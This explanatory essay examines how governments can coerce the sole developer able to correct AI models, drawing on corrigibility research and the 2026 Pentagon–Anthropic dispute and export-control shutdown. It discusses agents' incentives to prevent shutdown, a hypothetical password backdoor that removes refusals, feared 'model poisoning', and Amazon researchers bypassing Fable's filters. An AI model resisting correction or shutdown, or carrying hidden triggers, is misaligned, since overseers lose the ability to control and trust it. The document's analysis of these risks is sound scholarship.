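# State coercion of an AI developer that alone can correct its models

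## How a government can take over one developer's power to correct its AI models

State coercion of an AI developer occurs when a government uses orders, threats or punishment to make a company run, change or switch off its AI models as the government wishes. It may be lawful or unlawful. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the most capable models and keep most of the control over them. Many people who work on AI safety think this is roughly right, since somebody has to be able to stop or repair a faulty model, and the company that built it is the obvious candidate. But governments have power over these companies. The resulting risk was mostly theoretical until 2026, when the American government used its powers on Anthropic twice, once to try to remove usage limits on the company's Claude models and once to switch two of them off.

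### What a developer controls

Correction authority is the power to halt an AI model, change it, or decide who may use it. A holder is a person or body with all or part of that power. In practice, the power consists of control over the model's weights, training process, servers, safeguards and access.

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it. A developer can revoke other kinds of access, but it cannot take back copied weights. Developers also rely on the state most for protecting the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that keeping weights from a determined foreign state may be impossible without government help. A company that accepts such help gives its own government considerable access to the systems that hold the weights.

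Developers change a model's behaviour through training, and outsiders see little of that training. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the "constitution" in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave, made this point in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself and not for the company. The constitution is public, but much of the process that turns it into behaviour, including some of the training techniques, is kept private. His example of what could be hidden in that process is a backdoor that makes the model stop refusing requests when someone gives a password.

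The servers are only partly under the developer's control, because a government may be able to gain access to them without the developer's help. The Defense Production Act, an American law for steering industry towards defence needs, lets the President control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government could use it to take control of the supply of computing power and so stop private training runs, though she adds that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

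Safeguards include refusals trained into the model, filters around it, and terms in a customer's contract. Contract terms are easier to remove than trained refusals, because retraining takes engineers and time while changing a contract takes only a signature. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that the limits in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon were contractual. Anthropic had already said that it would not necessarily train the military's models on the same constitution. So a developer can keep one version for the public and another for the state without users of the public version noticing. The developer also controls access, deciding which people, firms and countries get an account.

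The effects of coercion depend on whether a government wants a model stopped or altered. Halt authority is the part of correction authority that covers switching a model off or withdrawing access to it. A government that controlled it could cut off a foreign country, a newspaper it dislikes, or everyone. Users would notice immediately, and the developer could restore the service later if it had kept the weights. Modification authority covers retraining a model, replacing it, or changing its safeguards. A government that controlled this could make the developer remove refusals, slant answers about politics, report on users, or plant Carlsmith's backdoor, and could do so without anyone outside the developer knowing. But altering a model requires more employees to take part than stopping it does, and any of them might refuse or tell others.

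On balance, the power to modify models seems more dangerous to lose to a government than the power to stop them, mainly because modification can be done in secret. That could change if AI systems come to do most of the work in an economy. Carlsmith observes that a system that withheld its labour could then shut down whole institutions. A government that ordered AI systems to stop working could do the same.

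### Corrigibility, and the argument in steps

An AI is corrigible if it does not resist being halted or changed by those with authority to correct it. The idea comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which sets a somewhat stricter standard. A corrigible agent in that paper tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' control over any new systems it builds. An agent that maximises some measure of success will usually score higher on that measure if it keeps pursuing it, so by default it has a reason to avoid both shutdown and retraining.

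In the formal model by Soares and colleagues, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent scores by its normal goal. If they do, it scores by a second function that rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent can gain by preventing the press when this reward is too low, even if it does somewhat worse on its normal goal, and by provoking the press when the reward is too high. They looked for a way to avoid both incentives but left the general problem open.

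In this model, the agent observes that the button has been pressed but learns nothing about who pressed it or under what threat.

The same gap runs through newer work. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, considers updates that arrive through "designated channels". A goal counts as corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even with a guarantee that such updates would never change its goal. To build a goal like that, Hudson first gives the agent a free option to refuse updates, so that sabotaging the channel is never worth any cost. The reward for an action then becomes

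Q₀ + δ (if the agent accepts updates), or Q₀ (if it refuses),

where Q₀ is the value of the action under the original goal, calculated as though the agent had refused, and δ is a small bonus. Accepting loses the agent nothing by this reckoning and earns it δ, so it accepts. In Hudson's tests the method produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and, as a change to the prompt, in language models.

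A variable in the formalism equals 1 if an update signal came through a designated channel and 0 if it did not, so it equals 1 even when the developer sends the signal through that channel under threat of arrest. In the impact statement, Hudson asks who should be able to use the channels, which the mathematics doesn't address, and warns that changes could serve narrow interests.

Put together with some ordinary facts about companies, this gives an argument:

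1. The model accepts being halted or changed through channels that its developer controls.
2. The developer keeps its staff, offices and money in some country, and in the end it must obey that country's government.
3. So the government can decide what comes through the channels.
4. The model treats what comes through the channels as correction, whoever decided on it.
5. So the government can correct the model without ever touching it.

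Step 1 holds for today's models even where corrigibility training has failed, because Hudson notes that developers currently rely on models either accepting changes or being unable to resist them.

The argument depends most on step 2, which is also the easiest step to attack. A March 2025 post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, makes the case for it (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all cognitive work). The post argues that existing American law on military technology is broad enough to make "see you in court" a foolish answer to officials. It also argues that evading the government with jurisdiction over a laboratory's staff and leaders is very hard if the full government is motivated. The first claim deserves some caution, because the post's author disclaims any legal expertise and took part of the legal survey from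 chatbots. Anthropic did go to court in 2026. The condition in the second claim matters more, because a ministry can want something that a judge then forbids. Whether a company "must obey" therefore depends on how united the state is and how long the company can hold out.

Several writers distinguish corrigibility from obedience, which complicates step 4. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) separates a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals (the people or bodies it acts for), from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. Carlsmith also denies that corrigibility means obedience. Claude may refuse an instruction from Anthropic, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not undermine Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut it down or retrain it.

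If the training works, the government can't get the model to do something forbidden just by making the developer tell it to. The government can still make the developer retrain the model until it no longer objects, though this takes more work. A coerced decision is arguably not legitimate, but a model that may judge legitimacy has grounds to resist any correction it dislikes, which corrigibility should rule out. It also has little evidence to judge by, because engineers acting under duress use the same credentials as engineers acting freely. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls the design of agents that defer to legitimate authority while still refusing misuse an unsolved problem, and it is hard to see how a model could be made to resist coerced correction without sometimes resisting honest correction too.

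### Why leave the authority with the developer at all?

The best argument for developer-only authority starts from ordinary security. An attacker can hack, bribe or impersonate anyone who can order a change to a model. If a regulator and a foreign institute could each retrain the model on their own say-so, as well as the developer, an attacker would have three targets instead of one and could pick the weakest. Several holders can also disagree. A model that receives contradictory corrections from two of them has to choose between them, and correction is the one matter on which its designers wanted it to exercise no judgement.

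A single holder of this power is also easier to blame. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose models whose one overriding goal is to empower a designated human principal to guide, correct and control them. They see a clear relationship between principal and AI as an advantage because it lets people hold somebody responsible for what the AI does. They would surround the principal with certification, audits, liability law and technical limits that apply whatever the principal commands, and they leave control by several principals to long-term research. Their paper sets out a research programme, and no results yet show whether such a model can be built.

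Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical government-run project, expects the technical teams who work directly with models to learn of new dangers first. The same should be true inside a company, so outsiders who share the authority to correct its models might not know what to ask for, or might still be deliberating when a fix is due.

All of this holds up well against thieves and hackers. But a government already knows who has access to the models and can force the developer to use that access on its behalf. If only one developer in one jurisdiction can correct the models, that developer is a single point of failure, a part whose capture is enough to defeat the whole system. The developer's expertise then becomes a liability, because whoever coerces the developer gains that expertise along with the power to correct the models.

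The protections that Potham and Harms suggest don't protect against this either. States administer certification and liability law, so they can use both to pressure a developer. The technical limits would be more effective, except that a developer able to retrain the model can presumably train them out. Whether it would be safer for more parties to hold the power to correct the model depends on whether the same government can coerce the others too, and on how many of them have to agree.

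### Five kinds of coercion

The methods a government can use differ in how much the developer has to do and how much evidence they leave for a court or newspaper to find.

An order to act requires the company to do something it would not otherwise do, such as retraining a model or handing over its weights. The usual instrument is a compelled-access order, which makes a company open, hand over or alter a system it controls. The Defense Production Act might also work, since it lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. Because these orders depend on the company's labour, the company can stall or argue that what the government wants can't be done.

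An order to stop needs far less, because the company only has to withdraw a model or close some accounts, and officials can check that it has complied by trying to log in. The June 2026 export-control order against two Claude models was an order of this kind.

A government can punish a company for refusing its demands while leaving it formally free to refuse. It can cancel contracts, withhold licences, or warn other firms away, as the Defense Department did when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Abiri reports that no American company had received that label before. Because such punishment is public, its effect on other developers may be larger than the damage to the target.

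A government can bypass the company by pressuring individuals. It can imprison an executive or an engineer or revoke their visa, and its police may be able to reach their family. The person who holds the deployment credentials may have only a weekend to decide whether to comply, while a large company can pay lawyers to fight a demand for years.

Secret cooperation is the hardest to study. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes an imagined scene in which a couple of officials visit each leading laboratory and explain that their bosses would just like to follow its progress. They say it's nothing official and they hope it doesn't become official. Because there is no order, the laboratory has nothing to appeal or publish. The scene isn't evidence that such visits happen, but it shows how little a government might need to do. Some companies will cooperate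 because they agree with the request, which isn't coercion, but an outsider can't easily tell agreement from fear.

A government with a serious aim will probably mix these methods. Officials can ask quietly, threaten a punishment, and keep a formal order in reserve.

### "Soft nationalization" and what came after it

In 2024 some writers on AI policy began to use the term "soft nationalization" for the way they expected the United States government to take control of AI companies, gradually and as worries about national security grew. They argued that it would not seize the companies outright, because the companies were too large and American lawmakers too attached to private competition. The measures they described ranged from reporting duties and security clearances, through seats on company boards, to full purchase. One was a rule that would let a federal agency terminate a running AI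 system, which would have given the state part of the legal authority to halt such systems.

The term covers much that is not coercion, such as defence contracts, which give the government influence but which a company can usually decline. The account's forecast was partly right. Washington has preferred influencing companies to owning them, but the idea of a central state project has persisted. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

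Officials seem to have used whatever power was most readily available, rather than escalating step by step as the 2024 account led readers to expect. A mild measure was already in force in 2024, an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. The government withdrew it in January 2025. A year later it applied the supply-chain label, which is ordinarily reserved for foreign adversaries, and then issued the export-control order.

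### When a government's command is legitimate

Many people see nothing wrong with a government controlling how AI models are corrected, since nobody elected the developer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a scale for rating AI governance on which the top mark for corrigibility requires an outside authority, set up by statute, that can correct, modify or halt a system and has demonstrably done so. The rating is "strained" if correction happens mainly through voluntary compliance or a company's internal mechanisms, and "failing" if there is no external mechanism at all. By that standard, it is a defect for the developer alone to hold this authority, and giving a state the power to overrule the developer would fix it.

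Abiri argues that publishing its reasoning makes Anthropic transparent but does not give it a democratic mandate. In 2023 the company tested an alternative by inviting about a thousand Americans, chosen to be representative, to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The result overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri interprets the overlap as 50% divergence, which is a bit strong, since a principle missing from one list need not conflict with anything on the other. This does not undermine Abiri's broader argument that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether armies use AI to pick bombing targets, and that the answer should not depend on one chief executive's fortitude.

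Safety is another argument for government control. If governments controlled the most advanced AI, fewer organisations would have it, so there would be fewer chances for a reckless release or malicious use. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* presents this argument but does not endorse it, because government control would also concentrate power and could set off a race between states.

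Carlsmith regards elected government as the best-tested way of expressing what the public wants, and would like much more democratic action on AI. But he thinks no one can safely hold this power alone, and that sole control by a government, especially by one unchecked branch, could enable tyranny. He draws a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States but doesn't make them.

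The democratic argument is strong, but it supports public law, and a particular official's demand may have little basis in law. The authority of a demand on a developer therefore depends more on its legal basis than on the fact that it came from a government. A statute that a legislature passed for the purpose carries more authority than an old one stretched to fit. The Defense Production Act shows how far what a law's wording seems to allow can differ from what courts or Congress would accept.

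Most other checks depend on publicity. Carlsmith hopes that companies will have to publish any change to their models' constitutions, so that people can protest if a company replaces a constitution that limits the model with one that tells it to obey one man. He concedes that a company could keep the change secret, which a government can order it to do.

The test for court review is whether an independent judge can hear an objection, preferably before the order takes effect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates systems on this too, and gives lower ratings where the right to object exists on paper but the people affected lack the information or money to use it. Those people include users, who may never learn that their model has changed. The company's own rules don't give them a tribunal either. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security,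 no independent body settles disputes over what Claude's constitution means.

An order's reach is the number of people it affects who have no vote in the country that issued it. Carlsmith thinks even a wholehearted decision by American democracy would not be enough, because the lives at stake are all over the world. An order that binds only a government's own use of a model is easier to defend in this respect than one that changes the model for everyone.

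Whether a takeover can be reversed depends partly on which power the government has taken. If a court strikes down an order to halt a model, the developer can turn it back on, although the interruption will already have harmed people who relied on it. A hidden change to a model lasts until someone who knows about it removes it. Copying a model's weights is irreversible, even if the order to copy them was lawful, public and approved by a judge.

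## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its usage limits

In the winter of 2025–26 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to give up its last two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused. The government then tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and from every firm that does business with the armed forces. The dispute was over contract terms, but in the lawsuits that followed, both sides had to explain who controls a model once a government is running its own copy. Two federal courts reached different answers on whether a developer's power to retrain its models can make it a security risk.

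### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a separate line of models called Claude Gov. The fullest account of what happened next is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August and which rests mostly on undisputed facts. The military's terms were already looser than the public's. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. With both prohibitions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to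 $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began negotiating over a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also thought surveillance law was out of date because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that legislators never considered, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out the monitoring that worried him. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

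On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, so a demand that Anthropic had disputed now applied to every AI supplier. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

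President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon, before the deadline had passed. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that depended on it, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct any commercial activity with the company. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from buying Claude subscriptions even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

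The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. By then civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, were dropping Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they lasted. That estimate was never tested, because Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March.

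### What the Defense Production Act might have allowed

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Under the Act, the President can order a company to accept a defence contract and perform it ahead of its other work. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A company can't use its other contracts as an excuse, because the Act protects it from liability if it breaks them to comply. The Pentagon routinely uses these priority orders for ordinary military equipment.

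An order to Anthropic could have been narrow or broad. A narrow order, which is closer to what Hegseth threatened, would have required the company to supply the same Claude it already sold, but without the two contractual limits. The government would have had a fairly good argument for this, since Anthropic was already selling the product to the military. But the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have said that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government would presumably have replied that the rule covers terms like price and payment, and that otherwise any supplier could defeat the Act by writing its own list of forbidden uses.

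The broad form, which would have required Anthropic to retrain Claude or strip out its safeguards, is much harder to fit into the Act. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic had not yet made a Claude without refusals. Officials could answer that it was only a variant of an existing product, as Claude Gov had been. Anthropic could also raise the constitutional objection that Apple made in 2016, when the FBI wanted to force it to write software. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so neither of the courts that heard Anthropic's cases had to decide whether the Act permits such an order.

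The threat was also in tension with the other one. To use the Act, Hegseth would have had to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, but to designate the company he had to treat it as a danger. Someone could believe both, because an unreliable supplier does the most harm to a customer that can't manage without it. A six-month phase-out also fits that view, since removing a system during a war carries its own risks.

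Other conduct is harder to explain. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." If Michael really feared sabotage, a signed contract should not have reassured him. In April agencies including the National Security Agency were reportedly starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and the White House was discussing further collaboration. Lin thought this conduct inconsistent with a genuine belief that the company was an adversary. The two threats were consistent, though, as ways to pressure Anthropic to agree, and that is probably the best explanation of why Hegseth made both in one meeting.

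### Who controls a model that the Pentagon is running

Michael's four-page memorandum was the government's entire analysis. His main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's lines. A private company would then have had the authority to halt systems in use in a war.

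Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to evidence that the government did not rebut. The company trains a version of the model and hands it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that resemble real tasks, comparing its answers with baselines and with human responses, and the Pentagon then decides whether to deploy it. The deployed copy doesn't learn or change, and Anthropic can't see what people type into it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the company can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic can't patch a model as it would ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to accept it.

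The government changed its argument in response. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael still said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers described the danger as "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would put something harmful into a future version of Claude.

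These facts complicate the argument that whoever coerces the developer controls the model. That argument assumes that the developer has working access to the model, but Anthropic could neither halt nor modify the Pentagon's copies. The Pentagon could stop using a copy whenever it liked. This arrangement resulted from how the Pentagon took delivery, not from coercion, and any customer with enough money and secure computers could presumably ask for the same.

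This is a drawback for safety. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in a version the military was running, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but it could not recall the model. Anthropic also could not see or block violations of its two usage limits, so the limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word and on how a court might respond to a breach of contract.

A government that already has a copy of a model can gain only two things by coercing the developer: looser contract terms for that model and a different model next time. The developer has some leverage because it can refuse to supply the next model, and a model that is no longer updated loses much of its value within a year or so as better ones come out.

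Anthropic's training choices stay with a copy of a model after delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial model rather than a government one. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, apparently without being threatened. The findings about static copies do not apply to the models that Anthropic itself serves to the public. It can withdraw those at any time, which is why the government was able to have two of them switched off in June 2026.

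### The government's case

The government mainly argued that a supplier should not make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The armed forces answer to an elected president and to the law, and on this view a supplier that adds its own prohibitions substitutes its judgement for theirs. Anthropic agreed that private companies don't make military decisions. It also accepted, as Lin did, that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, so the lawsuits challenged the punishment rather than the demand itself.

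Michael cited two incidents as evidence that the veto was more than theoretical. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, his alarm is understandable, because a commander would not want to have to call a company during an attack. In the second incident, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation that media reports identified as the capture. Michael took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to interfere in either case.

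The government's other argument was that it could not see inside the product. Parloff (2026) reports in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a diary of the July hearing before Lin, that the government worried a new version might contain undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality. This is Carlsmith's backdoor, except that here the government suspects the developer. The worry is reasonable, because tests catch only the behaviour that testers think to provoke. But it applies to every company that sells such models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". That left its distrust of Anthropic in particular, on which government lawyers asked the courts to defer to Hegseth. A brief quoted by Law & Crime places deference "at its apex" for predictions about national security.

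The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defended the government after it lost in California. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. He said a company may criticise the Pentagon or decline its business, but the Pentagon must be able to make demands of a supplier its missions depend on. Thayer had also filed a brief supporting the government in Washington. His point about dependence is fair, but "control" is a strong word for a promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The word fits future versions of the model better than the ones the Pentagon already had.

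### Why the government lost in California

Anthropic sued in two places on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes behind the designation go to different courts. The California case covered Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, and the designation under the older statute, from 2010. Judge Lin's order went against the government on almost everything, but she rejected a claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

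To win on free speech, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The evidence of motive was clear. Hegseth's post accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum gave its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin gave two main reasons for thinking it wouldn't have. First, the limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the company and cleared it for secret work. Second, the government said it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the new clause would not have removed the supposed danger.

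The second reason is weaker than the first, because the refusal could itself have made officials distrust the next version. But that distrust doesn't explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor couldn't use it for non-military work. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

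Lin held that due process normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to reply before publicly branding it a threat and taking away its right to compete for federal work. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had said much the same nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Notice would have helped Anthropic, because the central technical claim against it was wrong and the company could have explained why in a letter.

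The 2010 statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert tampering, whereas Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it would not agree to. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It had to consider less intrusive measures, the obvious one being to stop buying Claude, but its records contain only a stock sentence declaring that none were available. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, produced the assessment instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

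The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic had no legal basis, but they never withdrew it and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. Law firms had meanwhile been advising military contractors to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. An order like this can have much of its effect before a judge reviews it, because a contractor with a small Claude account and large Pentagon contracts has little reason to test whether the Secretary has the authority he claims.

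Lin set the designation aside and ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

### The second statute and the appeals

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Congress assigned challenges under that law to the D.C. Circuit alone. On 8 April three judges there refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of American civil rights cases, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

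Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach". On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one, a split that the judges' remarks had suggested.

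Anthropic lost mainly because of how the court read the verb "manipulate" in a 2018 law. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and it does not mention adversaries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on a small news site, quotes Katsas's opinion at length. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." When the company pointed out that it had no back door or kill switch, he answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

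Katsas also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This can happen without remote access, because a static model may still refuse halfway through a task if its training inclines it to.

The majority was much more lenient toward the Pentagon than Lin on the remaining points. It saw no retaliation, because Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term and not for its views on regulation. It considered the missing notice harmless, since the company got the Pentagon's materials on 19 March and Hegseth turned down its request for reconsideration on 3 June. It also said Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" instead of using gentler measures, and did not have to examine every use of Claude by every contractor.

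The majority's reading of "manipulate" in effect treats the authority to modify a model as a security risk in itself, and every developer that trains its own models has that authority. A defence secretary couldn't sensibly exclude all of them, so the natural choice would be to exclude those that refuse his demands. Henderson, in dissent, thought the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", showed that "manipulate" meant deliberate deception, and that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

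The two rulings are formally consistent. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Together, the rulings keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including where contractors would supply it, but allow civilian agencies to use it and contractors to deal with Anthropic on other business.

Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's warning that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had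 reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In California the government appealed against Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Supreme Court may make the final ruling on both statutes, which could take years.

### Other developers under the same government

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that it had many other vendors, that none of them had raised these concerns, and that none would ever hold a veto over it. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI hours after the Pentagon announced that it would cut ties with Anthropic. Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in every such contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted it. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei, who had just lost the customer to OpenAI and was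 not a neutral judge, called this "safety theater" in a memorandum to his staff that later leaked.

A government needs only one capable supplier that will accept its terms, so limits on what it may do with AI hold only if every supplier refuses. Having more developers therefore makes these limits less likely to hold, though people sometimes assume it protects against the capture of any one developer. If five suppliers would each refuse with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and a sixth would lower it further. In practice the decisions aren't independent, because each company can see what happened to Anthropic. Henderson described the choice its replacement would face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

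The other suppliers may have protected Anthropic, because Hegseth could buy from them instead of forcing Anthropic to comply. If Claude had been the only model good enough for the military, he would have had a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic kept its two limits and its authority over future versions of Claude, but it lost a customer and any say over how that customer uses AI.

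None of this divided the authority to correct any particular model. OpenAI can't retrain or halt Claude, and Anthropic can't do either to OpenAI's models, so each company remains a single point of failure for its own. All of them are also subject to the same courts, procurement rules and defence secretary. According to Clearinghouse, some OpenAI and Google employees went against their employers' interests by filing a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities.

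## The June 2026 export-control order that switched off two Claude models

Anthropic could halt the models it served to its other customers, though not the copies of Claude that the Pentagon ran. On 12 June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department left the company little choice but to halt Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The letter only forbade giving foreigners access without a licence, but within five hours no customer anywhere could use either model. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards and promised officials a larger part in its future releases.

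### The day of the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic thought the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, so it gave Mythos, the less restricted version, only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable was the public version, with filters meant to block dangerous requests.

Officials already distrusted the way Anthropic chose who could use its Mythos models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, before Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

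Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a supplier of its computing power, found a way around some of Fable's filters and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

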